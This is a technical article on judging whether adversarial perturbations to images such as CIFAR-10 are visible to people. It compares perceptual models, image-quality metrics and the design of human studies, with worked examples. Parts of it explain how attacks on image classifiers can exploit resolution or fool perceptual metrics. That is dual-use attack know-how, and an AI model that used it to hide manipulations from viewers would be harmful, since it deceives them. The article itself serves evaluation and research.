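### How studies with people have displayed CIFAR-10

Sharif and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 pictures at their original size, double size and fourfold size. From 60 cm on the 96-dots-per-inch monitor, the finest stripes at these sizes would have about 20, 10 and 5 cycles per degree, with thresholds of roughly 9.1%, 2.0% and 0.65%. In their test with changes of up to 10% of the range, or about 25 code values, participants named the object correctly in 91% of clean pictures and 79% of attacked ones. Participants could use whichever size helped them, so these figures don't measure performance at any one size.

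Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 2,571 people online for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They chose this dataset partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary. A person may therefore mislabel a perturbed CIFAR-10 picture for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies large changes that leave the classifier's answer correct but make the picture unrecognisable to people, the opposite of the usual attack. The test page shows every picture at 256 by 256 on-screen pixels, using nearest-neighbour scaling, so that smoothing and differences in size don't affect the comparison. Borji says this gives every participant "the same effective magnification".

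This is true of the number of on-screen pixels per image pixel within one dataset, but not of physical size or visual angle, which depend on the participant's screen and viewing distance. On the 96-dots-per-inch monitor, the picture fills about 6.5 degrees from 60 cm and 9.7 degrees from 40 cm. On a 27-inch 4K monitor without system scaling, it fills 3.8 degrees from 60 cm. The magnification also differs slightly between datasets. CIFAR-10 pictures grow exactly eightfold, but the 28-pixel digits of MNIST, also used in the study, grow by a factor of 9.14, so some of their pixels must be wider on screen than others.

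For CIFAR-10, the uncertainty about visual angle has little effect on the threshold for the finest detail. Over this range of angles, the finest stripes have 1.7 to 4.2 cycles per degree, and the threshold stays between about 0.4% and 0.55%. If the same page showed a 224-pixel picture, its finest stripes would have 12 to 29 cycles per degree, and the threshold would range from about 2% to over 20%. The protocol therefore works much better for CIFAR-10 pictures than it would for ImageNet pictures.

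Borji's pilot with five participants also shows why naming a picture correctly isn't evidence that its perturbation is invisible. Participants named 85% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They still named 88% correctly when the root-mean-square change was about 11.5 code values, which is more than the usual budget allows, and 63% when it was about 23. These percentages are rough, because there were only 12 to 23 judgements at each level of change. But a change of 11.5 code values in such a coarse mosaic would be far above the detection threshold on flat grey.

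Setting the viewing distance as a multiple of the picture's height keeps the visual angle the same however much the picture is enlarged. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* uses a distance of seven picture heights, at which a CIFAR-10 picture has about 4 image pixels per degree.

### Attacks before and after enlargement

Many modern networks take larger pictures than CIFAR-10 provides, so software enlarges them first. The attack can come before or after this step. If it changes the 32-pixel picture and the software then copies each pixel into a 7-by-7 block to reach 224 pixels, all the screen pixels in a block change together, and the attacker controls only 3,072 values. If the attack changes the enlarged picture instead, the attacker controls 150,528 values and can set each one independently. A paper can report either attack as "CIFAR-10 at 8/255".

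An attack made before enlargement can look very different to a viewer from one made after. Suppose both 224-pixel results appear at their original size on the monitor, 60 cm away. The finest possible stripes have about 2.8 cycles per degree if the attack came before enlargement and about 20 if it came after, so the threshold rises from 0.4% to about 8%. An attack made after enlargement can also use coarser stripes.

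It can also fool networks with smaller changes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) compared the two orders using a system that distinguishes CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 ones. Its network takes 384-pixel pictures, so the software enlarges each thumbnail twelvefold. The score below is the chance that the system ranks a random CIFAR-10 picture as less like CIFAR-100 than a random CIFAR-100 picture, and 50% is no better than guessing. The two scoring methods measure distance from familiar pictures in different ways, and the budget was 1/255.

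| Scoring method | No attack | Attack at 32 × 32, then enlargement | Enlargement, then attack at 384 × 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 93.11% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 90.13% | 71.84% |

With the same budget, the attack after enlargement did far more damage, though it also had 144 times as many values to change. The test used at most 128 attacked pictures, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Rounding is a bigger concern, because the attack moved in steps of about 0.08 code values and Fort estimated the scores at exactly 1/255 by interpolating between steps. They therefore don't show how well the attacks would work from saved 8-bit files.

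*Multi-attacks* (2023) varies the attack's resolution more finely. It resizes a CIFAR-10 picture to a chosen size, adds a perturbation of that size, and then rescales the result to 224 pixels for the network. The perturbation's resolution can therefore change while the network's input size stays fixed. A visibility study could use the same design to vary how coarse the perturbation is while keeping its budget and the final picture size constant.

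Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain why more pixels help the attacker. If an attack shifts each of d input values by ε in the harmful direction, the effects add up. In a typical untrained network, the effect of changing one value by a fixed amount is proportional to 1/√d, because designers scale the initial weights that way. The total effect is therefore proportional to ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and the total effect by 8.

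To test this, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels and trained a separate network for each size. Vulnerability rose with size roughly as predicted, although the larger pictures contained no new information and accuracy on clean pictures stayed the same. Training the networks on attacked pictures weakened this effect, and enough such training removed it. The perturbations were limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2 code values, so rounding to whole code values would erase all of them.

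Both enlarging and shrinking pictures can make a network easier to attack. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 at 16, 32 and 64 pixels, using bilinear resizing. Without a defence, the network trained at the original 32 pixels was the most robust against all four attacks they tried. The enlarged pictures gave attackers more pixels to change, while the shrunken ones had probably lost detail that the network needed. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained poorly at the other two sizes, so the CIFAR-10 results are less reliable.

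Photographs with real extra detail show a similar trend. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels and trained separate networks for each size. They measured the distortion needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of pictures. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the root-mean-square change needed against the most robust network at each size fell from about 6.6 code values at 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400. Against an undefended network based on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, the change needed at 400 pixels was only about 0.1, which rounding would mostly erase.

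In these experiments, attackers who work on the larger picture can use a smaller budget and a finer grain. The advantage depends on the viewer seeing that larger picture. If someone shrinks an attacked picture from 224 pixels wide to 32 by averaging, each new pixel combines 49 old ones, and independent changes of ±8 shrink to a standard deviation of about 1.1.

A budget is therefore clear only if the paper gives the picture size at which it applies. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes an attack on networks with several input sizes, written for a competition that measured distortion at 299 by 299 pixels. The attack therefore worked on the 299-pixel picture and included the resizing step in its calculations. The resizing function also had to match the one in the competition's code. Older versions of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, resized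 pictures differently, which lowered the success rate of attacks that stopped as soon as they fooled the networks.

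## Predict visibility with models of human vision

The test pattern's visibility can be predicted by comparing one contrast with one threshold. A real perturbation on a photograph requires this comparison at every point in the picture, for coarse and fine changes in both brightness and colour. A visible-difference model is software that makes all these comparisons and combines them into a single prediction.

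### How ColorVideoVDP compares two pictures

*ColorVideoVDP* is a recent model with public code. The user supplies the original picture, the altered picture and the viewing conditions. For still pictures, the calculation has six steps:

1. Convert the code values of both pictures to light, including reflections from the room.
2. Separate the light into three channels: black-white, red-green and yellow-violet.
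3. Split each channel into bands, from coarse detail to fine. The viewing distance and pixel spacing determine how many cycles per degree each band contains. Contrast within a band is the local deviation divided by the luminance of the surroundings.
4. Multiply each contrast by the eye's sensitivity to that band, taken from *castleCSF*.
5. Compare the two pictures point by point, with an allowance for masking.
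6. Combine the differences into one score.

Because sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, the result of step 4, C′, counts multiples of the detection threshold, as *ColorVideoVDP supplementary* (2024) shows. Step 5 then calculates the visual difference D:

D = |C′(altered) − C′(original)|^2.264 / (1 + M)

M is the masking signal. To compute it at each point, the software takes the smaller of the two pictures' contrasts, blurs it over the neighbourhood and adds a contribution from the other colour channels. Where the original is flat grey, it has no contrast, so M is zero.

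On the 96-dots-per-inch monitor, viewed at 60 cm with a white of 80 cd/m², the test pattern has a C′ of about 1.6 after a small fitted correction, and D is about 3. If the same stripes lie on a texture that has five times its threshold contrast in that band, and the masking weight is 1 (chosen for illustration), M is 5^1.303, or about 8, and D falls to 0.3.

The fitted weights also show that colour detail masks changes in brightness well, while brightness detail hardly masks changes in colour. A faint red-green pattern can therefore stay visible over grey gravel that would hide a black-white pattern, even if the two are equally visible on a plain background.

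Step 6 takes a root-mean-square over the picture and combines the bands and channels in a way that favours the largest differences. The score is

Q = 10 − 0.044 × E^0.93

where E is the combined difference. Identical pictures score 10. The unit is the just-objectionable difference (JOD), and a loss of one JOD means that 75% of people would pick the better picture in a direct comparison.

### Viewing conditions the user has to enter

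The inputs are much the same as in the earlier hand calculations. The second column gives the values for the test pattern viewed at a desk.

| Input | Example |
|---|---|
| Width of the screen and number of pixels across it | 50.8 cm, 1,920 pixels |
| Viewing distance | 60 cm |
| Luminance of white and of black | 80 and 0 cd/m² |
| Room light and reflectivity of the screen | 0 lux (dark room) |
| Curve and colour range | sRGB |

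Both pictures must also be the size, in screen pixels, at which people see them. If people see a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged eightfold, the user should enlarge the original and the attacked version by that amount, with the same method, before running the model. Otherwise the model predicts visibility for a thumbnail less than a centimetre wide.

### A high quality score can hide a visible pattern

Working through the published equations by hand for the test pattern gives these approximate scores:

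| Viewing distance | Contrast ÷ threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| 60 cm | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| 120 cm | 0.24 | 10.0 |

The scores change with distance in the right direction, but the 9.9 is misleading. It means that about 52% of people would prefer the original in a direct comparison, which is close to chance, even though the stripes are above their detection threshold. By the same equations, the score drops to 9.5 only when stripes across a whole grey picture reach about four times their threshold contrast.

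This is probably because the model was calibrated on judgements of quality, many of them about plainly visible faults, and a faint pattern can be detectable without making a picture noticeably worse. Some researchers nevertheless treat high scores as evidence of invisibility. In *Streaming across viewing conditions*, Hammou, Krasula and colleagues (2026) took scores above 9.5 as a sign that the compression in their reference videos was below the visible threshold, though they also compared the videos with the originals by eye.

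For a claim of imperceptibility, a probability of detection is more useful than a quality score. Mantiuk, Hammou and Hanji (2023), in *HDR-VDP-3*, describe a model that can produce either, depending on the task the user selects:

- "Quality" gives a JOD score.
- "Detection" gives the probability of detecting any difference between the two pictures.
- "Side-by-side" gives a map of the share of people likely to notice a difference in each part of the picture.
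- "Flicker" gives the same kind of map for pictures that swap places every half second.

The website of HDR-VDP warns that visibility and quality serve very different purposes and don't necessarily correlate well.

For photographs, the "side-by-side" task in HDR-VDP-3 is probably a better choice than "detection", because Mantiuk and colleagues calibrated it on large sets of marked differences in pictures. They calibrated "detection" on stripes and discs, and expect it to be better for simple patterns but possibly worse for complex images. Unlike ColorVideoVDP, HDR-VDP-3 simulates light scattered inside the eye and the effects of age. But it works on luminance alone, so it can miss a perturbation that mainly changes colour.

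"Detection" is less reliable for very fine patterns. According to HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results*, one set of calibration measurements used a 24-inch screen at 93 cm, with 60 pixels per degree and stripes of up to 16 cycles per degree. One-pixel stripes on the desk monitor at 60 cm have 20 cycles per degree, which is above that range, but in a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged eightfold they have 2.5, which is well within it.

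### How well the models match human data

In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 measures on the kind of patterns that vision scientists show to observers. They checked whether each measure's output increased with multiples of the human threshold, and assumed about 60 pixels per degree and a white of 100 cd/m². The table gives some of their alignment scores, which are correlations, so 1 is the best possible score.

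| Measure | Accepts a viewing distance | Detection on flat grey | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorVideoVDP | Yes | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| FLIP | Yes | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| PSNR (brightness only) | No | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| CIEDE2000 | No | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | No | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| SSIM | No | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

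ColorVideoVDP has the highest detection score of all 34, but it had an advantage because the standard for this test, castleCSF, is also part of the model. FLIP filters both pictures for the viewing distance and then compares colours and edges. Its simplified filter exaggerates coarse differences, and FLIP hardly accounts for masking.

Well above the threshold, a pattern's coarseness has little effect on how strong it looks, but none of the 34 measures reproduced this. A model that correctly predicts that two perturbations are visible may therefore still be wrong about which looks worse.

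Hammou, Krasula and colleagues tested predictions for real pictures at different distances. Thirty people made 25,762 comparisons of compressed videos on 55-inch televisions, from 1.1 and 2.2 metres and at two brightness levels. Distortions were less visible from further away and on the dimmer screen. Some compression faults that people saw from 1.1 metres were invisible from 2.2 metres.

Among 35 measures, ColorVideoVDP was in a large group near the top. The widely used PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS did very poorly, even after the researchers adjusted the pictures for viewing distance. The models with built-in contrast sensitivity also predicted the effect of distance imperfectly, with errors from 2.67 to 3.51 on a scale where about 1 means only measurement noise remains.

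The adjustment for distance multiplies the picture's width and height by 60 divided by the number of pixels per degree, so a picture seen at 120 pixels per degree shrinks to half size before the comparison. Hammou, Krasula and colleagues don't expect it to work reliably at shorter distances, where the factor is above 1 and enlarges the picture. That includes the desk monitor at 60 cm, which has 40 pixels per degree.

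### PSNR and its two cut-offs

Papers on adversarial attacks rarely use models that include the viewing conditions. According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), researchers assess imperceptibility with measures such as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, or by asking people to tell the original and perturbed images apart. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures because individual measures can disagree, but none of them accounts for the screen or the viewing distance.

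PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, restates the root-mean-square change r in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / r)

If every value changes by 8, PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(31.9), or 30.1 dB. If every value changes by 2, it is 42.1 dB. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* (Nakajima, Maeda et al., 2025) states that people can't perceive changes when PSNR is above 40 dB and SSIM is above 0.985. It takes these thresholds from earlier work, apparently a study of lossy compression. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Kwon and Baek, 2026), which covers attacks on software that builds 3-D scenes from photographs, describes 30 dB as the commonly accepted threshold. Changing every pixel value by 8 on a 0–255 scale gives a PSNR of about 30.1 dB, which is just above Kwon and Baek's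 threshold but almost 10 dB below the other.

The 40 dB rule corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 code values, and the 30 dB rule to 8.06. Since the root-mean-square change can't exceed the largest change, any perturbation with a budget of 2/255 passes the first rule, and any with a budget of 8/255 passes the second. Nakajima and colleagues report PSNR values of 43.3 to 44.6 dB for attacks at 2/255, but no attack within that budget could have scored below 42.1 dB, so these values add no independent evidence that the changes are invisible.

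Both cut-offs also ignore how the changes are arranged and how far away the viewer sits. On flat mid-grey, stripes eight pixels wide and alternately 2 code values above and below the background have a PSNR of 42.1 dB, so the 40 dB rule classes them as invisible. From 60 cm, however, their strongest frequency component has about 11 times the threshold contrast. The original test pattern is invisible from 120 cm, but the rule classes it as visible because its PSNR is only 30.1 dB.

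A similar problem occurs with photographs. *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (2021) shows the same picture with two perturbations, both at 19.46 dB. The perturbation that follows the picture's features looks clearly better than the one that spreads random noise evenly.

A picture can also have a high PSNR despite large local changes. Kwon and Baek set a budget of 16/255 but report that the largest change in each picture averaged 0.187 of the range, about 48 code values. PSNR was still about 36.7 dB because most values changed much less.

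### SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the average brightness, contrast and structure of small windows in the two pictures. A value of 1 means that they are identical. With the usual constants, its value for the test pattern on flat grey depends only on the change d in code values:

SSIM = 58.5 / (58.5 + d²)

A change of 8 gives 0.48, a change of 2 gives 0.94 and a change of 1 gives 0.983. Nakajima and colleagues' limit of 0.985 therefore rules out even stripes of 1 on flat grey, while their PSNR limit allows stripes of 2. None of these values depends on viewing distance.

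Hammou, Cai and colleagues found that SSIM reacts most strongly to the finest detail, where human sensitivity is low. Its detection score of 0.06 reflects this bias. MS-SSIM, which repeats the comparison at several scales, comes closer to human sensitivity and scored 0.68. An attacker who optimises plain SSIM may remove fine grain but leave coarser blotches that people see more easily.

LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Although nobody trained it to reproduce masking, it does so well, so it can be useful for comparing perturbations on textured photographs. It performs worse on flat backgrounds, where its sensitivity peaks at different stripe widths than human sensitivity does.

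LPIPS is itself a neural network, so it can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested whether small perturbations could reverse LPIPS's ranking of which of two pictures is more similar to a third. For the AlexNet version, an attack that changes very few pixels reversed 82% of the rankings. An attack that minimises LPIPS could therefore lower its score by exploiting the metric's errors, without becoming harder for people to see.

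### Attacks that use just-noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that people can see. Some attacks estimate it for each pixel and allow larger changes where the estimate is higher. *Active Image Indexing* (2022), which adds perturbations that make copies of a picture easier to find, argues that a uniform limit such as 8/255 suits human vision poorly. It calculates the altered picture as

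altered = original + α × JND × tanh(δ)

where δ is the perturbation under optimisation. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no value can change by more than α times its JND. The estimates are higher on textured areas and in the blue channel. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses the same approach to hide watermarks, with an adjustment for dark backgrounds.

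Such maps are a better guide than a uniform budget to where to put the changes. The maximum size of the changes also depends on the free parameter α. If α is 2, the perturbation can be twice the estimated threshold.

The estimates also depend on the conditions under which people judged the original test patterns. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), which uses two JND models to guide an attack, reports that researchers first derived such models for image compression. The screen and viewing distance used to set the constants in these attacks remain unclear, and the formulas have no input for either.

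For a particular pattern, however, one can calculate the viewing distance at which a formula would be right. The formula in *GreedyFool* gives a threshold of about 3.2 code values for the test pattern. On the desk monitor, the castleCSF equations give about 0.8 code values at 30 cm, 3.7 at 60 cm and 27 at 120 cm. The two thresholds match at about 57 cm, a normal distance for a desk. At half that distance the formula allows changes about four times too large, and at twice that distance it is far too strict.

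Enlargement causes the same kind of error in attacks that measure texture. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* bases each pixel's sensitivity on the variance in the n-by-n-pixel square around it. Viewed from 60 cm, a square three pixels wide spans 0.08 degrees at the picture's original size and 0.6 degrees after eightfold enlargement. The attack makes the same changes in both cases, although the eye sees a different texture.

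### Attacks that use colour distance

The colour attack of Zhao, Liu and Larson, known as PerC, minimises CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look.

The formula's origins limit what it can predict. *ColorVideoVDP* explains that formulas of this family describe uniform patches of colour, and that the standard conditions exclude luminances below 1 cd/m² and room light above 1,000 lux. On a screen with a white of 80 cd/m² in a dark room, greys with a code value below about 30 are darker than 1 cd/m².

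A bigger problem is that PerC ignores spatial detail, because it applies the formula to single pixels, each about a fortieth of a degree wide on the desk monitor. One-pixel stripes and eight-pixel stripes with the same code values get the same colour distance, however far away the viewer sits. This is why CIEDE2000 did no better than PSNR in the detection test.

Shifting a perturbation from brightness into colour may also hide it less well than CIEDE2000 predicts. Hammou, Cai and colleagues found that, for strong patterns, the formula gives too little weight to colour contrast relative to brightness contrast. CIEDE2000 was designed for small differences, so this result may not apply to faint perturbations. But an attack that minimises CIEDE2000 will tend to produce whichever changes the formula underestimates, and grey texture does little to mask changes in colour.

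A model such as ColorVideoVDP can check for this, because it filters the two colour channels separately according to viewing distance. FLIP also accounts for colour and distance, but with cruder filters.

### Where the models are untested

No published study seems to have run ColorVideoVDP or HDR-VDP-3 on adversarial images and checked the predictions against observers. The models' accuracy on other distortions is only indirect evidence, and it varies with the type of distortion. *Evaluating the Performance of Existing Full-Reference Quality Metrics on High Dynamic Range* (2018) tested HDR-VDP-2, an older version of HDR-VDP-3, and found a correlation with ratings of 0.93 for compression but only 0.36 for a mixture of noise, blur and brightness shifts. Adversarial perturbations often look more like noise than compression.

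The calibration data for ColorVideoVDP do include a similar distortion, a simulated display fault that gives every pixel a fixed random brightness error in each colour. The errors have a standard deviation of 6% to 9% of the pixel's light, which on mid-grey is comparable to random changes of about 3.5 to 5 code values. However, participants saw the fault at 77 pixels per degree, which makes the grain about half as wide as on the desk monitor at 60 cm. Random errors also lack the structure of a real attack.

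Some of the other calibration data came from online experiments, for which the developers had to estimate screen properties and viewing distances. The model may therefore account for viewing conditions less precisely than its detailed inputs suggest.

ColorVideoVDP is differentiable, so an attacker could calculate how each pixel affects its score and optimise a perturbation to fool a classifier while keeping the score high, much as other attacks use LPIPS or CIEDE2000. A high score would then be weaker evidence that the perturbation is hard to see, because the attack would have searched for patterns whose visibility the model underestimates. A different model, or people, would have to check the result.

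All these models also compare two pictures, while someone inspecting a suspicious file usually has only one. People may not recognise an altered picture on its own, even if a model predicts that they would notice the difference side by side. A perturbation that is invisible side by side may become visible when the two pictures alternate in the same place, which is why HDR-VDP-3 has a separate "flicker" task.

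*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* collected human ratings for six attacks, with perturbations ranging from imperceptible to severe, under recorded viewing conditions. Running ColorVideoVDP and HDR-VDP-3 on the same images, with those conditions as input, and comparing their predictions with the ratings would show how accurate the two models are for adversarial images.

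## Test visibility with human observers

Models of human vision can predict whether people will see a perturbation, but checking the prediction requires an experiment with human observers. The result depends on the observers' task, whether they see the original image, how long they look, the screen, and the viewing distance.

### The task

Experimenters can give observers four kinds of task:

| Task | Example question | What the answers measure |
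|---|---|---|
| Detect | Which of these two pictures differs from the original? | Whether people can see the perturbation |
| Compare | Which of these two altered pictures looks more distorted? | Which perturbation is easier to see |
| Rate | How annoying is the change, on a scale from 1 to 5? | How strong or unpleasant the change looks |
| Classify | Is this a cat or a dog? | Whether people still recognise the picture |

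Only a detection task tests visibility directly. Borji's pilot showed that people can classify a picture correctly through plainly visible speckle. If observers can't say which of two attacks looks more distorted, both may be invisible or both may be equally obvious.

Ratings are quick to collect, but observers understand the categories differently, as Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*. The step from "imperceptible" to "perceptible but not annoying" also may not look as large as the next step down. An average rating of 4.5 therefore has no fixed relation to a detection threshold.

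### Whether to show the original

Experimenters can imitate the inspection of a suspicious file without its original by showing observers one picture at a time. They mix altered and unaltered pictures because observers may mistake the grain in some ordinary photographs for a perturbation.

Observers notice a difference much more easily when the original and perturbed images alternate in the same place than when they appear side by side. Alternation makes the difference appear as a change at a fixed point, whereas side-by-side viewing requires observers to remember a detail while their eyes move to the same spot in the other image. A claim that people cannot tell two images apart is therefore stronger if it holds when the images alternate.

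### Forced choice and false alarms

In a forced-choice test, each trial contains an altered picture and an unaltered one in random order, and the observer must pick the altered one even when unsure. Suppose the observer sees the perturbation in a share s of trials and guesses in the rest. Half the guesses are right, so the share of correct answers is

p = s + (1 − s)/2, which gives s = 2p − 1

At 75% correct, the observer has detected the perturbation in half the trials. Men and colleagues define this point as one just-noticeable difference (JND).

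The alternative is to show one picture, or one pair, and ask whether the observer sees a change. The share of "yes" answers then depends on caution as well as eyesight. To separate the two, the experimenter needs trials without any perturbation, in which each "yes" is a false alarm. A common measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. Suppose Anna says "yes" to 80% of altered pictures and 60% of unaltered ones, while Ben says "yes" to 30% and 5%. Anna's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.6, and Ben's is −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1. Ben sees the perturbation better, although he reports it far less often. In a forced-choice test, the same sensitivities would give about 66% correct for Anna and 79% for Ben.

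False alarms can be common. Men and colleagues asked people online to compare pictures with their originals and rate the distortion from 0 (imperceptible) to 4 (very annoying). Some of the "distorted" pictures were identical to the originals, yet their average rating was above 1, the grade for a perceptible change. Men and colleagues suspect that participants expected distortion, because nearly every other pair had some, and hesitated to say they saw none. Without the identical pairs, an average rating above 1 would have looked like evidence of visible distortion.

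Forced-choice answers can be biased towards one side of the screen. In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) included comparisons between two identical pictures and found a clear preference for "right". This preference disappeared when they removed unreliable participants. Putting the altered picture on each side equally often stops such a bias from raising or lowering the score.

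Both studies also offered a "not sure" button and counted each use as half a correct answer. The button makes the task less tiring, but it may hide weak sensitivity, because people who feel they are guessing are often right slightly more than half the time.

### Viewing time and number of trials

Men and colleagues showed most comparisons for five seconds and gave observers eight seconds to answer. Testolina and colleagues allowed up to 30 seconds when observers switched between pictures by hand. Even if observers miss a perturbation in a glimpse too short for an eye movement, someone who can study the picture may still notice it.

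Small experiments can't show that a perturbation is invisible. If observers pick the altered picture in 11 of 20 trials, their 55% score looks like guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 77%, which includes the 75% threshold. With 110 correct out of 200, the interval is about 48% to 62%, which excludes 75% but is still consistent with occasional detection. These intervals treat all trials as equivalent, but a perturbation may be obvious on a photograph of the sky and invisible on one of gravel, so the results for each picture matter as well as the average.

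An experimenter can use a staircase to find a threshold efficiently. One common version makes the task harder after three correct answers in a row and easier after each mistake. It settles where the observer has a 50% chance of giving three correct answers in a row. If p is the probability of a correct answer on each trial, then p³ = 0.5 and p is about 79.4%.

An adversarial perturbation in an 8-bit file can grow only by whole code values. Near the visibility threshold, these steps may be too coarse, since going from 1 to 2 doubles the contrast. Moving the viewer or the screen, as Ashraf and colleagues did in tests with stripes, allows finer steps. Attacking the picture again at each budget could change the pattern as well as its strength, so scaling a single perturbation up and down gives a cleaner threshold.

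### Screen size and distance in online studies

A laboratory can measure its screen with a light meter and hold the observer's head in place with a chinrest. Online experimenters have to use participants' actions to estimate the screen's size and its distance from the observer. *Controlling for Participants' Viewing Distance in Large-Scale, Psychophysical Online Experiments* (Li, Joo and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-part method for this called the "virtual chinrest".

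The first uses a bank card, which is 85.6 mm wide in almost every country. The participant holds a card against the screen and moves a slider until a picture of a card matches it in size. If the picture is then 324 pixels wide, the screen has 324/85.6, or about 3.79, pixels per millimetre.

The second uses the blind spot, the part of each eye's view that falls where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The participant closes the right eye and looks at a black square with the left, while a red dot moves away from the square to the left. When the dot vanishes, the participant presses a key. This happens at about 13.5 degrees from the square, so

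viewing distance = distance from square to dot / tan(13.5°)

If the dot vanishes 545 pixels from the square, which is 144 mm on this screen, the viewing distance is 144/0.240 = 600 mm.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a laboratory. The average error was 2.4 cm for 19 people using a physical chinrest at 53 cm. It was 3.25 cm for 12 people sitting on ordinary chairs at 43, 53 and 66 cm, though their true distance was less certain because they could move their heads. For this group, the estimates were about 3 cm too long at the nearest distance and about 3 cm too short at the furthest.

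Much of the remaining error probably comes from differences between people's eyes. In the two experiments, the measured edge of the blind spot ranged from 11.5 to 16 degrees from the centre of gaze. For a person sitting at 60 cm, those extremes would give distance estimates of 51 and 72 cm. Most people are closer to the average. The standard deviation is about 1 degree, which changes the estimate by about 7%.

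They then used the method online with 1,153 volunteers, whose estimated viewing distances ranged from 17.4 to 68.3 cm, with a mean of 47.3 cm. The table shows how this range would affect the visibility of the test pattern if everyone had the 96-dots-per-inch monitor with a white of 80 cd/m². The thresholds come from the *castleCSF* equations, and the last column uses the 17% contrast of the strongest wave in the stripes.

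| Viewing distance | Cycles per degree | Threshold | Contrast ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4 cm | 5.7 | 0.7% | 23 |
| 47.3 cm | 15.6 | 4.5% | 3.8 |
| 68.3 cm | 22.5 | 11% | 1.6 |

An online study that didn't account for viewing distance would average results from people who see the stripes easily with results from people who can barely see them. Even a small error in distance matters near the threshold. Moving back 3.25 cm from 60 cm raises the threshold from 8.0% to about 9.2%.

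Participants also moved during the experiment. Li and colleagues measured viewing distance three times in about ten minutes, and the standard deviation of each participant's estimates averaged 3.9 cm. They consider one measurement enough for an experiment this short and recommend repeating it in longer ones. Repeating the measurement also seems worthwhile in short experiments if the pattern is close to its visibility threshold.

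Some studies calibrate the screen's scale but don't measure viewing distance. In *The Role of Stimulus Uncertainty and Curiosity in Attention Control*, the researchers asked participants to match an on-screen shape to a bank card and sit 60 cm from the screen. The software calculated all visual angles using that distance. Anyone who sat at 47 cm would have seen everything about 27% larger than planned.

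#### What remains unknown

The card gives the size of a CSS pixel, so the experimenter knows how large the picture is but not how the browser enlarged it. Saving the browser's scaling ratio with the answers helps, and so does enlarging the picture in the file beforehand by copying pixels.

Neither part of the method measures screen brightness, display gamma or room light. Participants can estimate gamma by matching greys, but they may change the screen brightness or room light afterwards. Their eyesight is also unknown unless the experiment tests it.

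Men and colleagues asked online participants not to enlarge pictures in the browser or lean closer to find small differences, but this instruction is hard to enforce.

Online experimenters also have to exclude careless answers. Testolina and colleagues kept a batch of answers only if it was correct on at least 70% of the comparisons between an original and its most distorted version. This removed 47% of the batches. Nearly everyone should notice a difference that large, so inattention probably caused most of the failures. Some may have come from people with dim screens or poor eyesight, and excluding them makes the remaining group better at seeing faint changes than the public is.

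Li and colleagues consider distance control unnecessary for some studies in which each person sees every condition. In a comparison of two attacks, for example, each viewer sees both pictures from the same distance. But if one perturbation is fine and the other coarse, the fine one may be easier to see at 30 cm and the coarse one at 70 cm, so the experimenter still needs to know the distances.

### Enlargement and flicker

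Image compression researchers have a similar problem, because the faults they look for are often nearly invisible. They make their tests more sensitive by enlarging the pictures, alternating each with its original, and amplifying the difference between the two.

Men and colleagues measured the effects of zooming and flicker using ten photographs, which they distorted in seven ways, including blur, noise and compression, at 12 levels from 0.25 to 3 just-noticeable differences (JND). Online participants judged which of two distorted versions was closer to the original, or which flickered more when each alternated with the original eight times a second. For zooming, the researchers cropped the picture to half its width and height and enlarged the crop twofold.

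| Presentation | Correct answers | Measured size of a 3-JND distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, side by side | 77.0% | 3.1 JND |
| Zoom | 80.0% | About 4 JND |
| Flicker | 84.7% | About 5 JND |
| Zoom and flicker | 88.0% | About 6.5 JND |
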